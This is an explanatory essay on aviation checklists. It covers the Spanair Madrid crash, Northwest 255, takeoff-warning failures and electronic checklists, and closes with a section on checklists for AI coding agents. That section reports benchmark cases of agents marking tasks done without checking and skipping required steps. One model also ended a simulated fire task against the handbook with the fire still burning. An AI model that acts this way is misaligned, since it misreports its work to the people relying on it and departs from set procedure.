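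The flight was due to leave at 13:00. The crew taxied out with the flaps at 11 degrees, and at 13:24 the tower cleared them for takeoff. About a minute and a half later they reported a "slight problem" and asked to leave the runway. The heater on the outside air temperature probe was on when it should have been off on the ground, and the reading had climbed to 104°C. The captain telephoned Spanair's maintenance centre, which suggested resetting a circuit breaker, but he had already tried that. The crew taxied back and parked at a remote stand at about 13:42.

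Spanair had a replacement aircraft available, but the crew decided to wait for the mechanics' opinion. The mechanics found that the aircraft could legally fly without the heater if the crew expected no icing, so they disconnected it by pulling its circuit breaker. The day was hot, and the cabin warmed up while the aircraft stood on the ground. The captain remarked on the long delay, and the first officer phoned someone to say he would have to change his plans.

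According to CIAIAC, the flight that had taxied out earlier ended when the crew shut down the engines, and a new one then began. The crew did not fully treat it as a new flight. At 14:07 the first officer used the ground-control frequency to request permission to start the engines, apparently because the radio was still tuned to it from the first taxi. CIAIAC took this as a sign that the crew had not started cockpit preparation over from the beginning.

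During the before-start list, the captain answered several items before the first officer had read them. After starting the engines, they began the nine-item after-start list at 14:12. The first officer read eight items, but before he could read the last one, flaps and slats, the captain asked him to request permission to taxi.

While the pilots waited for an answer, they calculated the takeoff thrust. They also discussed again whether the autothrottle would work without the temperature probe, which had worried the first officer since the repair. Neither pilot went back to the ninth item. At 14:14 the captain called the controller to ask how long they would have to wait, although the radio was the first officer's job. The aircraft then began to taxi.

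The flight data recorder ran only while the parking brake was off. It recorded the flaps at 11 degrees until the aircraft parked and at zero once the aircraft moved again, so they must have been retracted at the stand.

### Four chances to set or notice the flaps

Two of the chances came during the after-start list. The first officer was supposed to move the flap handle, and then both pilots were supposed to compare its position with the flap display and answer "set and checked". Spanair used do-confirm, so interrupting the reading should have caused the crew to miss only the check. But ground staff had to signal that the area was clear before anyone moved the flaps, and most Spanair pilots investigators interviewed said that the captain then asked for the flaps. So in practice, the action and its check happened at almost the same time.

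A first officer who had flown with this captain said he was the kind of pilot who asked for flaps. This suggests that other captains did not always ask, and the manual did not settle whether they should. The recording contains no request from the captain that day. CIAIAC could not determine why the first officer did not move the flap handle, but thought that he was used to acting on the captain's request and never heard one. The captain may have asked for taxi clearance when he would normally have asked for flaps, in which case the same lapse caused the crew to miss both setting the flaps and checking them.

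The next chance came during taxi. The last item on the taxi list was the takeoff briefing, in which the pilots were to review the speeds, thrust, flaps and any limits imposed by the repair. The first officer read the item, but the recording contains no reply from the captain, and CIAIAC concluded that the pilots omitted the briefing. They had probably given it an hour earlier, on the first taxi, and CIAIAC thought the captain might have seen no need to repeat it. Lacagnina (2012), in *Lift Deficit*, a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, writes that the first officer called out a flap setting during the briefing too, which does not match the official account.

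An unlit light should also have alerted the pilots during the taxi checklist. The fifth item covered a system that adds thrust if an engine fails, and its "ready" light stays off unless the slats are extended for takeoff. At this item, the captain said they would try the autothrottle and set the thrust by hand if it did not work. Neither pilot seems to have noticed that the light was off or recognised what that meant. Lacagnina adds that the pilots were chatting with a flight attendant in the spare cockpit seat as they taxied.

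The last chance to notice that the flaps were not set came as the aircraft turned onto the runway. The before-takeoff list, which Spanair called "takeoff imminent", ended with "final items", and the first officer recited these from memory. On the recording he says, "final items, we have, sorry, eight, eleven, aligned, eleven, stowed". Eight was the centre-of-gravity setting and the first eleven was the planned flap angle, and he could read both from a panel on the central pedestal. For the second eleven he should have looked at the flap display, which must have shown zero. It could have shown 11 degrees only if independent sensors on both wings had failed and given the same wrong figure. CIAIAC considered that highly unlikely and concluded that he had not looked at the display.

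Eleven was an easy answer for the first officer to give because it was the planned setting, he had just said it, and the flaps had actually been at 11 on the first taxi. Spanair's procedure required the captain only to supervise the final items, not to reply to them. At that moment the captain was steering the aircraft into line with the runway and had to look outside.

Spanair covered the flaps on three lists, compared with Northwest's one, so it had followed Degani and Wiener's advice to repeat critical items. But only the after-start item required a spoken challenge and an answer based on what the pilots saw. One of the others was a briefing that pilots could easily regard as already done, and the other was recited from memory. The checks were also far from independent, because hurry and the pilots' memory of the earlier taxi could weaken all three.

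The takeoff warning did not sound, and investigators could not establish why. The stall warnings began as the aircraft left the ground. The first officer asked whether an engine had failed, and the captain asked how to turn off the warning voice. The pilots briefly reduced thrust and then pushed the levers fully forward. The aircraft rolled as far as 32 degrees to the right, climbed to 40 feet and came down after ten seconds in the air. According to a summary by the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, it hit the ground 60 metres right of the runway centreline, went down an embankment and broke up in a stream bed, where it caught fire. Of the 172 people on board, 154 died, including all six crew. The other 18 were seriously injured.

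### The official causes and the pilots' objections

CIAIAC concluded that the crew lost control because the aircraft stalled immediately after takeoff with its flaps and slats retracted, following a series of mistakes and omissions. It found that the crew did not recognise or correct the stall, and that they had missed the wrong configuration because they did not use the checklists properly. It named two contributing factors: the failure of the takeoff configuration warning, and poor teamwork that allowed the crew to depart from procedure after unplanned interruptions.

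The official college of Spain's commercial pilots objected strongly. COPAC's *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) called the official report inconsistent and of little value for preventing accidents, and argued that it did not keep to the international rule that investigations must not assign blame. COPAC carried out no new investigation and had no access to the physical evidence. It listed six deficiencies that it considered the most serious:

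- Spain's aviation authority had extended the aircraft's airworthiness certificate without an inspection, and CIAIAC had not investigated this sufficiently.
- Spanair's programme for analysing recorded flight data was not fully working on this fleet, although the law required one, and the authority had taken no action.
- CIAIAC had relied on simulations of a flapless takeoff, for which the aircraft had no certification and the pilots had no training or procedure.
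- Spanair's rules for flying with faulty equipment restricted a captain's power to refuse an aircraft that the mechanics had released.
- CIAIAC had issued no alert after an MD-83, a closely related aircraft, took off from Lanzarote in June 2007 with its flaps and slats retracted and no warning. It published its report on that incident only in October 2009, more than a year after the Madrid accident.
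- In every report to the ASRS of an attempted flapless takeoff in which the warning sounded, the pilots had stopped or corrected the setting. COPAC concluded that a working warning would have prevented the accident.

None of the six objections challenges the finding that the flaps were retracted and that the crew missed this at each check. Most concern why Spanair and the authorities left the crew exposed. The Lanzarote objection is the most serious, because the commission that judged the crew had known for more than a year that an aircraft of this family could take off without being configured for takeoff and without a warning. COPAC's conclusion about the warning is plausible, but the ASRS evidence is selective, since a crew that ignored the alarm and crashed would not appear in a file of voluntary reports. CIAIAC did account for the failed warning, which appears in both its main statement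 of cause and its contributing factors.

COPAC reasonably objected to judging the pilots by the simulations. The pilots had ten seconds in the air, in a situation nobody had trained them for, and the stall warnings surprised them both. But CIAIAC admitted that its simulations could not reproduce the rolling and did not fully apply to the real flight. Neither the simulations nor the airworthiness certificate has any bearing on what happened to the checklists, and COPAC did not connect the certificate's extension with the missed flaps.

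COPAC also regretted that CIAIAC had not published a transcript of the cockpit voice recording. CIAIAC described the recording in detail but quoted only a few phrases from the cockpit, so anyone studying how the checklist broke down cannot check details such as how the captain worded his interruption or whether either pilot hesitated afterwards. The NTSB's published account of the Northwest cockpit conversation, by contrast, allows readers to question the board's explanations.

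The causes and contributing factors that CIAIAC listed also omit problems with the checklists, the manual and the rules governing them, which places more of the responsibility on the crew than the evidence supports. CIAIAC noted that Boeing's taxi list for the type began with the flaps, whereas Spanair put them at the end of the after-start list, and it quoted research advice to put critical items first. The Madrid crew read the first eight of the nine items on the after-start list, so they would very probably have read a flaps item at the start of the taxi list. CIAIAC also found that the manual did not make clear who should begin setting the flaps and did not cover a return to the stand because of a fault. Spanish rules required the authority to accept the manual that contained a checklist, but not to approve the checklist itself.

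### Holds and restarts

When a crew formally holds a checklist, both pilots know that it is unfinished and where to resume. Linde and Goguen argued that without a formal hold, a crew cannot be sure whether they have interrupted the list or abandoned it. They also recognised that once everyone has heard the hold, each pilot may expect another to restart the list.

Few crews seem to use holds. Only two of the 14 simulator crews did. They were rated highest and third-highest, and the second-highest crew had no interruptions. Most pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they very rarely called a hold, even at airlines that required it. A hold also depends on a pilot noticing that he has interrupted a checklist. At Madrid the captain would have had to call the hold, but he may have thought of his request as the next step in the departure.

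One US airline told crews to restart any list from the beginning after an interruption, so they didn't need to remember the exact line where they had stopped. Degani and Wiener thought this reasonable only for fairly short lists, and Spanair's nine-item after-start list would have been short enough. Crews that restart a list may answer the repeated items from memory, though, and they must still remember that they were interrupted.

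### Marking the place

Physical marks rely less on memory. Degani and Wiener often saw pilots slide a thumb down the card as they read, but the lines on most cards were too close together for a thumb to show the exact item. The pilot also had to keep the thumb there throughout the interruption, and the method worked only for the left-hand column. Ticking items with a grease pencil was awkward, particularly at night. Some pilots wrote the next item on a notepad. At one airline, several Boeing 737 pilots pulled out the folding compass to remind themselves that a fuel task was unfinished.

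One major US airline had built a way to mark finished items into the cockpit for its before-takeoff and landing checklists. In one version, the pilot moved a plastic slide over each finished item, leaving only the unfinished ones visible. In another, he switched off a light behind each line. These devices keep the pilot's place throughout an interruption, which fits Swain and Guttman's estimate that people omit items much less often when a list has a check-off. At Madrid, an uncovered flaps item would have stayed visible while the crew waited for taxi clearance, but it would have helped only if one of the pilots had looked at the panel again.

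A simpler provision in Spanair's manual was to put an unfinished list somewhere conspicuous. The pilot in one ASRS report adopted a similar habit after his crew let a mechanic push the aircraft back before they had finished the before-start list. The mechanic then had trouble disconnecting the tow-bar and asked whether one of the hydraulic systems was pressurised. After that, the pilot left any unfinished before-start list on top of the radar screen. This reminds the crew that the list is unfinished, but doesn't show them which item remains.

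### The completion call

Degani and Wiener recommended printing "checklist complete" as the last item on every list. They conceded that pilots usually know when a list is finished, but on a paper list the spoken call is the only reliable sign. At the airline they observed, many pilots omitted or mumbled the call when the card did not print it. The only sign then was the reader putting the card back on top of the instrument panel, which a pilot busy flying could easily miss.

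Spanair's manual required the call, but the cards its crews carried did not list it. Listing it would probably have led crews to make the call more often. That might have prevented the omission at Madrid if the captain had habitually waited for the call before asking for taxi clearance. Otherwise he would have had to notice that the call was missing while the pilot who should have made it was talking to the controller.

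### Starting again after maintenance or a return to the stand

A return to the stand interrupts all preparation for a flight, and mechanics may change settings while the aircraft is there. In one case, they moved the engine start levers, which the crew later found in the wrong position. Degani and Wiener expected captains to consider what work others had done and, if necessary, to run the full preflight checklist instead of the short one for intermediate stops.

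A rule requiring the Madrid crew to repeat their checklists would not have been enough, because they did begin the after-start, taxi and before-takeoff lists again. They did not finish the after-start list, left out the briefing on the taxi list and recited the end of the before-takeoff list. Treating the departure as a new flight might have slowed them down, and would have made it clear that the earlier takeoff briefing no longer counted.

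Spanair's full checklist before engine start had 59 items, but crews needed only 26 of them at an intermediate stop if one pilot stayed on board. If both pilots left, the crew had to read the full list but could still skip the system tests, including the takeoff warning test. On the second departure, the crew would have had to do that test only if the captain had decided to run the complete list.

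## Takeoff warnings and electronic checklists

If a crew misses the flaps on every checklist, the takeoff warning is the last protection. It did not sound before the accidents at Detroit, Dallas-Fort Worth and Madrid. A working warning is also silent when it detects no problem, so pilots cannot tell that it has failed unless they test it or a separate indicator shows the fault.

### How the warning works

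On the DC-9-82, one electronic unit produces the takeoff warning and 11 other alarms. The takeoff warning becomes active when the nose-wheel strut is compressed, which indicates that the aircraft is on the ground, and a throttle lever is nearly two inches forward of idle. The warning does not depend on engine thrust, so a crew can test it at the gate with the engines stopped.

The unit then checks that the slats are in a takeoff position and that the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, is within its takeoff range. The flap handle must match the takeoff angle the crew entered in a small computer on the central pedestal. The unit also monitors the parking brake, the automatic brakes and the spoilers, which are panels that reduce lift. After the horn, the voice names each control that is wrongly set, for example "flaps" or "slats".

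The flap comparison relies on the takeoff angle the crew entered. If the pilots enter the wrong angle and then set the flaps to match, the warning does not sound. The comparison protects well against forgetting the flaps but much less well against miscalculating the angle.

### Detroit: a dead power supply

After the Northwest crash, investigators recovered the warning unit almost undamaged. It passed its bench tests and then worked in another Northwest DC-9-82. An internal fault would have tripped an indicator that stays tripped until a mechanic opens the unit, but it had not tripped. So the unit itself had probably not failed.

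The best clue to why the takeoff warning on Flight 255 did not sound came from the stall warning. The warning unit has three power supplies, and two channels play the word "stall" slightly out of step, so pilots normally hear an echo. One channel shares power supply 2 with the takeoff warning, and the other uses supply 3. The NTSB found no echo on the Flight 255 recording, and its sound analysis matched the single voice to the channel on supply 3. The stall light bulbs were consistent with this. Hot filaments stretch in an impact, and the filaments in the first officer's light had stretched, but the captain's had not. Supply 2 had no power, so the takeoff warning could not sound.

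Other equipment on the same electrical circuit was working and the wiring to the unit was intact, so the board traced the loss to circuit breaker P-40, on the panel behind the captain's seat. The crash had broken the breaker, and the board could not decide between three explanations.

Someone may have opened the circuit breaker to silence a false alarm, since five other warnings shared its power supply. But the cockpit recording contains no such alarm, and investigators found no sign that anyone had touched the breaker. Alternatively, it may have tripped during a brief overload without the crew noticing. The first officer's check of the circuit breakers before engine start took no more than two seconds, and the breaker could have tripped after that.

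The remaining possibility was that the breaker looked closed but carried no current. Investigators removed 19 breakers that did the same job in other Northwest DC-9-82s. After several cycles of opening and closing, three did not conduct although their contacts appeared to touch, and a fourth conducted intermittently. The tarnish on P-40's contact was among the heaviest they saw. Such failures do happen, but typically after someone opens and recloses the breaker. The manufacturer knew of no case in which a closed, working breaker had stopped conducting without tripping.

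The warning had worked about two hours before the crash. A Northwest first officer who rode in the cockpit from Detroit to Saginaw, two flights before the accident, heard the voice call "flaps, flaps" as the aircraft turned off the runway at Saginaw.

The cockpit had a failure light for the warning unit, but it came on only for internal faults because the manufacturer had installed it to help mechanics. The manufacturer's safety analysis wrongly stated that a loss of input power would also turn on the light, and the FAA approved the analysis. An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved a correct version too, because it regarded the warning as non-essential. He believed pilots had other ways to check the aircraft.

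On Delta Flight 1141 at Dallas-Fort Worth, the takeoff warning did not sound because of a faulty switch. The Boeing 727's warning depended on the throttle for the third engine closing an electrical contact, and the contact did not close. The NTSB found that the 727's warning system had intermittent failures that were hard to detect.

### Madrid: the relay and the temperature probe

The stall voice on the Spanair recording had the echo, so supply 2 was working. This rules out the failure that silenced the warning at Detroit. CIAIAC concentrated instead on relay R2-5, a switch moved by an electromagnet. When the nose wheel is on the ground, this relay enables the takeoff warning and turns off the heater on the outside air temperature probe. In flight, it disables the warning and turns the heater on.

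The overheated probe that sent the crew back to the stand could therefore have been a symptom of a relay stuck in its flight position, which would also have disabled the takeoff warning. On an MD-88, a closely related aircraft, investigators cut power to the relay and advanced the throttles with the flaps and slats wrongly set. No alarm sounded, and the only abnormal reading was a hot probe. If the Madrid relay failed this way, the mechanics removed the only visible symptom when they disconnected the heater.

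Service records support a link between the relay and probe heating on the ground. Several airlines had 26 cases of this heating over 15 years, and replacing the relay fixed 25 of them. The relay was also the suspected cause in 72 of the 90 relevant cases that Boeing collected between 2000 and 2008. But nobody tested the replaced relays, so the figures do not show how they failed or how often the takeoff warning failed with them.

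The relay from the wreckage suggests a more limited fault. Investigators examined it three times between June 2009 and March 2011 and found that its coil worked. Two contacts in the heater circuit had at some point welded together and separated again, which would explain why the probe overheated only intermittently. But when investigators clamped one pair of contacts together, the contacts for the other circuits still moved normally, so a weld in the heater circuit would not have silenced the takeoff warning.

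| Possible cause at Madrid | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Relay had no power | Engine idle speeds, which depend on the same supply, were normal | CIAIAC ruled it out |
| Welded heater contacts | Found in the relay, but other contacts could still move | Explains the hot probe only |
| Broken wiring to the relay or warning unit | Fire and impact destroyed the wiring | Still possible |
| Failed throttle switches | Impact wrecked the central pedestal | Still possible |
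| False flap and slat signals | Needs two unrelated faults at once | CIAIAC thought it highly unlikely |
| Failed warning unit or power supply | Stall voice had its echo | CIAIAC ruled it out |

According to CIAIAC's report, both throttle levers must be forward for the warning to sound, so one failed switch could silence it. According to the NTSB's report, either lever is enough. If the NTSB is right, both switches would have to have failed at Madrid to silence the warning, which makes them a less likely cause. CIAIAC reached no firm conclusion about why the warning didn't sound. The evidence explains the hot probe well, but it doesn't prove that one relay fault caused both this and the silent warning.

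### How often to test the warning

On 1 September 1987, 16 days after the Detroit crash, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, advised airlines to test the takeoff warning before leaving the gate on every flight. Northwest had required its crews to test it mainly when they took over an aircraft. The NTSB wrote in one place in its report that all operators of the type had adopted the change, and in another that some had.

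Spanair required the test only before the first flight of the day. The manufacturer's manual called for it before the first flight and on "through flights", but did not define that term, which left some room for Spanair's policy. In March 2009 the manufacturer explained that the term meant the intermediate flights in a series flown by the same crew in the same aircraft, a definition that fits the Madrid departure.

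Suppose the takeoff warning fails once in 10,000 flights and an aircraft makes six flights a day. If the crew tests the warning only in the morning, the chance that it has already failed is zero at the first takeoff and 5 in 10,000 at the sixth, an average of 2.5 in 10,000. Testing before every flight would remove nearly all of that risk, leaving only failures between the test and the takeoff.

Either kind of test can miss an intermittent fault. The flight recorder showed that the Spanair probe had overheated on the ground six times in three days, but not before the first flight of any day, when the crew would have tested the warning. A test before the accident flight would have been more likely to find a fault, but a relay or switch might have worked at the stand and failed during the taxi.

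### Recommendations after the two crashes

In *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC*, the NTSB recommended that the FAA investigate the reliability of circuit breakers and write guidelines for the design of warning systems. It also recommended that the FAA require a change to the DC-9-80 series, which includes the DC-9-82, so that the failure light would come on if the warning unit lost power.

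A 1988 FAA study found 12 accidents or major incidents worldwide between 1958 and 1987 in which an aircraft was wrongly configured for takeoff. Six involved flaps or slats. The study recommended holding takeoff warnings to the standard for essential equipment, but the FAA did not apply that standard to existing aircraft. In 1993 it published guidance for certifying new designs that treated the loss of the warning as much more serious.

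The older aircraft kept their older systems. CIAIAC found that the Spanair crew in 2008 would still have had no indication if their DC-9-82's warning unit had lost power. It also pointed out a contradiction in the rules, which barred an airline from dispatching the aircraft with a failed takeoff warning but classed the warning as non-essential. Regulators therefore did not require a backup or an alert to tell the crew that the warning had failed.

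On 29 October 2008, after the Madrid accident, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required airlines in the European Union to test the takeoff warning before engine start on every flight of these aircraft. A week later the FAA issued an alert that recommended the test but did not require it. Spanair had already changed its own procedure by then. CIAIAC asked the FAA to make the test mandatory, and asked both regulators to review older warning systems against the standard for essential equipment. For new aircraft, it wanted a rule that either no single failure could disable the warning or the crew would receive a clear alert if one did. In 2011 CIAIAC noted that certification standards still allowed new designs without either protection.

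The warning catches errors when it works. CIAIAC found 52 ASRS reports of takeoff warnings on flights that did not end in an accident. The reports don't give a success rate, but they show that crews regularly reach the runway with an error that people missed and the warning system detected.

### Electronic checklists

A takeoff warning checks a few settings at the last moment. An electronic checklist can use similar sensors to check settings earlier, while the crew is still reading the list, and can also track where they are in it.

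The simpler kind of electronic checklist only displays the list and a pointer. A pilot selects a task-checklist from an index, moves a cursor to an item and acknowledges it, and the item changes colour. Skipped items keep their original colour, and most systems Degani and Wiener described did not let a pilot go on to the next list until he had dealt with them. But on one company's device, switching to another list before finishing erased the record of skipped items. One major manufacturer used green for finished items, while another used it for unfinished ones.

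Like the plastic slides at one airline, this kind of electronic checklist keeps an unfinished item visible after an interruption. A pilot can still acknowledge an item without looking at the control, because the computer records only what the pilot enters.

The other kind of electronic checklist senses the aircraft's state and clears completed items automatically. On the Airbus A320, the critical items appear on a screen before takeoff and landing, and each disappears when the aircraft reaches the required setting. If the flaps are retracted, the flaps item stays on the screen whatever the pilots answer. Airbus could have programmed all the normal checklists this way but included only those for takeoff and landing, so crews read the rest from paper.

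In early experiments, people made fewer errors with computer checklists than with paper ones. In 1980, Rouse and Rouse tested a display that dimmed each item when it was finished, and people using it were also faster than those using paper. In 1982, Rouse, Rouse and Hammer tested a system that also sensed the aircraft's state, using normal and abnormal procedures in a flight simulator. Errors again fell significantly, but the paper list was significantly faster. The researchers expected more training or a better keyboard to remove the delay. Degani and Wiener's summary of both experiments gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge whether the gain was worth the lost time.

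The designer of an electronic checklist also has to decide how much the pilot should still do. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, tested two designs in a NASA simulator and compared them with a paper checklist. One required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, and the other marked items as complete automatically. Twelve crews from one major airline took part, which is enough to show how pilots work with each design but too few to measure rare omissions.

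Acknowledging an item takes time and can become as automatic as a spoken reply, but it gives the pilot a reason to look at the control. If the computer marks the item itself, the pilot can save that effort but may stop looking. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied an engine shutdown in a simulator and warned that systems that track skipped items may solve some problems but create others. Later researchers called undue reliance on such aids automation bias. It can lead people to miss a problem the machine has not flagged, or to act on a wrong indication without checking it against other evidence.

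Boeing nevertheless adopted electronic checklists for its 777, and they were certified in 1996. In *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, Boorman (2001), who worked for Boeing, reviewed two decades of airline accidents to judge how many such a system might have prevented. He described electronic checklists as reducing or eliminating several kinds of error that occur with paper. This kind of review can identify accidents in which a crew skipped an item, but it cannot count errors that pilots might have made with the new system. Current Boeing and Airbus airliners also show failure checklists on cockpit screens. The FAA accepts both paper and electronic checklists, and an article it published in December 2023 describes paper as more work because a pilot has to hold it (FAA, 2023).

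### Dropping an item because a machine watches it

Boeing's rule for the 757 was to leave items off the checklist if the alerting computers would display them. The argument for this rule is good where the computer monitors a switch continuously and any failure of the computer is obvious.

It is much weaker for flaps. The aircraft takes off wrongly configured and without an alarm only if three things go wrong:

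P(no alarm, flaps wrong) = P(set wrong) × P(check misses it) × P(warning has failed)

Suppose crews set the flaps wrongly once in 1,000 departures, and the warning has failed on 2.5 takeoffs in 10,000, as in the example above. In 100 million departures, a careful check that misses 1 per cent of errors would leave 0.25 takeoffs with wrong flaps and no alarm. A poor check that misses half would leave 12.5, and no check at all would leave 25. Removing a poor check therefore only doubles the risk, while removing a careful one multiplies it by 100. Airlines that drop the item because crews merely recite it lose little protection, but they also lose the chance to improve the check.

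The formula assumes that the three failures are independent, but at Madrid they may not have been. The probe fault sent the crew back to the stand and disrupted their preparation. It has not been proven that the same relay also disabled the takeoff warning, but if it did, one fault weakened both the pilots' checks and the warning, and the formula understates the risk.

The FAA engineer at the Detroit hearing had defended a warning that could fail silently by saying the crew would check the aircraft. Under Boeing's rule, the crew could skip some checks because a computer would monitor those items. Either argument is reasonable if the safeguard it relies on is strong, but a designer cannot use both for the same control.

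Even a working computer helps only if the crew sees its message. In one ASRS report, the tower told a crew leaving San Diego that a hatch appeared to be open. The cabin was not pressurizing, so the pilot levelled off and the captain recalled the stored messages, which showed two open doors. The reporting pilot had cleared the screen during a fire-warning test before engine start, as his training required. He believed that any message still active would reappear by itself when the engines took over supplying electricity. He asked other pilots of the same aircraft, and some of them believed this too.

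## Checklists that an AI agent reads and answers itself

Unlike the Airbus A320's on-screen items, a checklist written for an AI agent has no sensors to confirm its items unless someone adds them. The same language model reads the checklist, makes the check, takes the action and reports that it has done both. The first officer on the Republic jet whose engines stopped over Utah was in much the same position, reading and answering the climb checklist alone.

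### How the list reaches the agent

Lasting rules usually go into the standing instructions, which the scaffold gives the model at the start of a session. Some come from the scaffold's developers and others from files in the user's project, such as CLAUDE.md. *OctoBench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow the instructions around a task, also counts tool descriptions and the scaffold's reminders as sources of instructions. An item in the standing instructions is there from the beginning, but no event prompts the model to return to it, which is the same weakness Northwest's taxi checklist had.

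A to-do list is closer to a cockpit card. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has tools for writing a task list and marking each task as to do, doing or done. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the scaffold shows the list to the model again before every turn. Its instructions require the model to keep exactly one task in progress and to mark each task complete as soon as it is done. This solves the paper card's place-keeping problem. But the model ticks its own list, so, as on the simpler electronic checklists, the list shows only what the model entered.

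The scaffold can also insert a reminder while the agent works. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured the effect of reminders to verify the work, issued either periodically or after each edit. They raised average scores on two coding benchmarks by 3.1 to 3.8 points. When the after-edit reminder arrived as a message from the user instead of the system, average scores rose by 5.4 points on one benchmark and fell by 0.3 on the other. On a third benchmark, one model gained 12.5 points and two others lost 12.5 each. On one benchmark, agents ran a command within two turns of at least 90 per cent of these user-style reminders, though the checks varied in how much they covered. These results concern edits that an agent can still correct, not steps that it cannot undo.

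### One item, from prompt to action

Suppose a project file contains the line "Before deleting a database, confirm that a current backup exists." The item can be lost at any of six points:

1. The scaffold puts the line into the model's context, the text the model works from, among many other rules. The model may not apply it.
2. The session outgrows the context, and the scaffold replaces the earlier text with a summary. The summary may omit the line.
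3. The model writes a command that deletes the database. It has to recognise that the item covers this command, which is harder if the deletion is a side effect of, say, rebuilding a server.
4. It has to call a tool that lists the backups, and do so before the deletion.
5. It has to read the result correctly. The backup may belong to another database, or sit on the disk that the command will erase.
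6. It marks the item done, whether or not it made the check.

The text cannot stop the command at any of these points; that requires a check by code or by a second model. Researchers have measured several of the losses, though mostly one at a time and on tasks other than deletion.

### Longer lists and the order of rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once and had a program check the answers. The rules were simple, such as a word limit, a required word or an exact opening. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that obeyed all of them, whichever of four formats Eliav used for the list. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

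This result sounds worse than it is, because the score counts only perfect answers. By the formula used earlier for paper checklists, a model that follows each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of 10 rules in 60 per cent of its answers and all of 80 in under 2 per cent. The share of individual rules followed falls more slowly as rules are added. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a benchmark called IFScale, in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best model still included 68 per cent of the words when given all 500, and most errors at high counts were omissions. In Kutomanov's own experiment, with word-replacement rules, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules at a 95 per cent success rate. That is an old model, and newer ones probably manage more.

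Measured compliance depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested models on up to ten instructions at once and used a program to check each one. According to Kutomanov, models followed all ten in 21.3 per cent of answers when the program scored them, but in 65.7 per cent when a language model did. An agent that judges its own compliance by rereading its work may similarly overestimate it.

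Rules about wording are only a rough substitute for rules about what an agent may do. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) is closer to practice. It converted explicit instructions in real projects' context files into scripts that checked the changes coding agents had made. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. If the same holds for safety rules, an average compliance rate is a poor guide to whether agents will follow a particular killer item, and a developer would have to test that item separately.

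Position has a less consistent effect. Degani and Wiener wanted critical items first because interruptions become more likely further down a list. That reason does not apply to a model, which reads the whole list at once, but some models do follow items at one end more reliably. Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini followed later rules less reliably. In an earlier experiment that Kutomanov reviews, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more often included the early words on a list, while two of the smaller Llama models more often included the late ones. On IFScale, models followed the first and last thirds of the list about equally well when there were few instructions. At 150 to 200 instructions they made noticeably more errors on the last third, and at the highest counts the errors were about even again. Eliav also moved the entire list between the system prompt and the user's message. With 160 rules, this improved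 results for two models, worsened them for two and made no difference for the fifth.

Position may also matter when two rules conflict. In a small example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent kept timing out because its instructions began with an emphatic order to read a file that it had no tool to open. Adding an exception below that order fixed two of four failing cases. Moving the exception to the top and stating that it took precedence fixed all four. The exception was moved and reworded at the same time, so it is unclear which change mattered.

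### Procedures carried out step by step

*MANTRA* (2026) tests agents on tasks governed by written procedures. Six models attempted 285 tasks five times each, and none reached a very high rate of compliance. In 76 per cent of the failed checks, the agent never made a tool call that the procedure required, or one that determined the order of another step. Weaker models tended to call a tool that changes data before calling any that reads it, which is the error a pre-action checklist is meant to prevent.

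*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in a simulated cockpit. It has 73 emergency tasks built from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The tasks include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not extend. The model acts as the monitoring pilot and works the aircraft's systems through tools that read an instrument, set a control or end the task. An imaginary captain flies the aircraft and never intervenes.

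The simulator hides facts such as whether an engine is burning and changes them only when the model has set the right controls, so the model cannot put out a fire by declaring it out. The simulator carries out unsafe actions without telling the model that they broke a rule, and records them permanently. A model that opens the air vents during a fire therefore fails on safety even if it closes them again. The 73 tasks have 259 safety constraints in total, and a run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal and violates no constraint.

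Twelve models attempted each task three times, making 2,628 runs. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Met every goal safely | Broke no safety constraint | Succeeded in all three runs of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
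| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

The models gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max succeeded about equally often but differed widely in how often they did something forbidden, so scoring safety separately distinguishes them. Across all models, 1,068 of the 1,604 failed runs achieved every critical goal, such as getting the engine going again, but left other required settings undone. Only 20 completed the task while breaking a safety constraint. The models had been told that normal indications do not mean the procedure is complete.

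In one electrical-fire run, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery on because it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". The handbook requires it to be off, and the simulated fire kept burning. The model read the fire warning five more times, decided that the warning might stay lit until a reset, opened the cabin vents, restored the power and ended the task. It had the correct information in front of it, like the pilots who misread a wrong setting as the right one. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded at an electrical-fire task.

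Yuan and colleagues told the models to recall the procedures from their own knowledge, without handbook text or a checklist. The benchmark therefore tests something like a pilot's flow without the list that normally follows it. Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs of four models. In 54.4 per cent of them, the model left out a step it had performed in another run of the same scenario, or undid a correct setting, without explanation. A written list would plausibly help most with these lapses, since the model evidently knew the step. In 39.1 per cent, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. A list would supply the correct procedure, but the model could still find a reason to skip an item. The benchmark did not test the models with a checklist, so the size of either effect is unknown.

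### Steps reported as done

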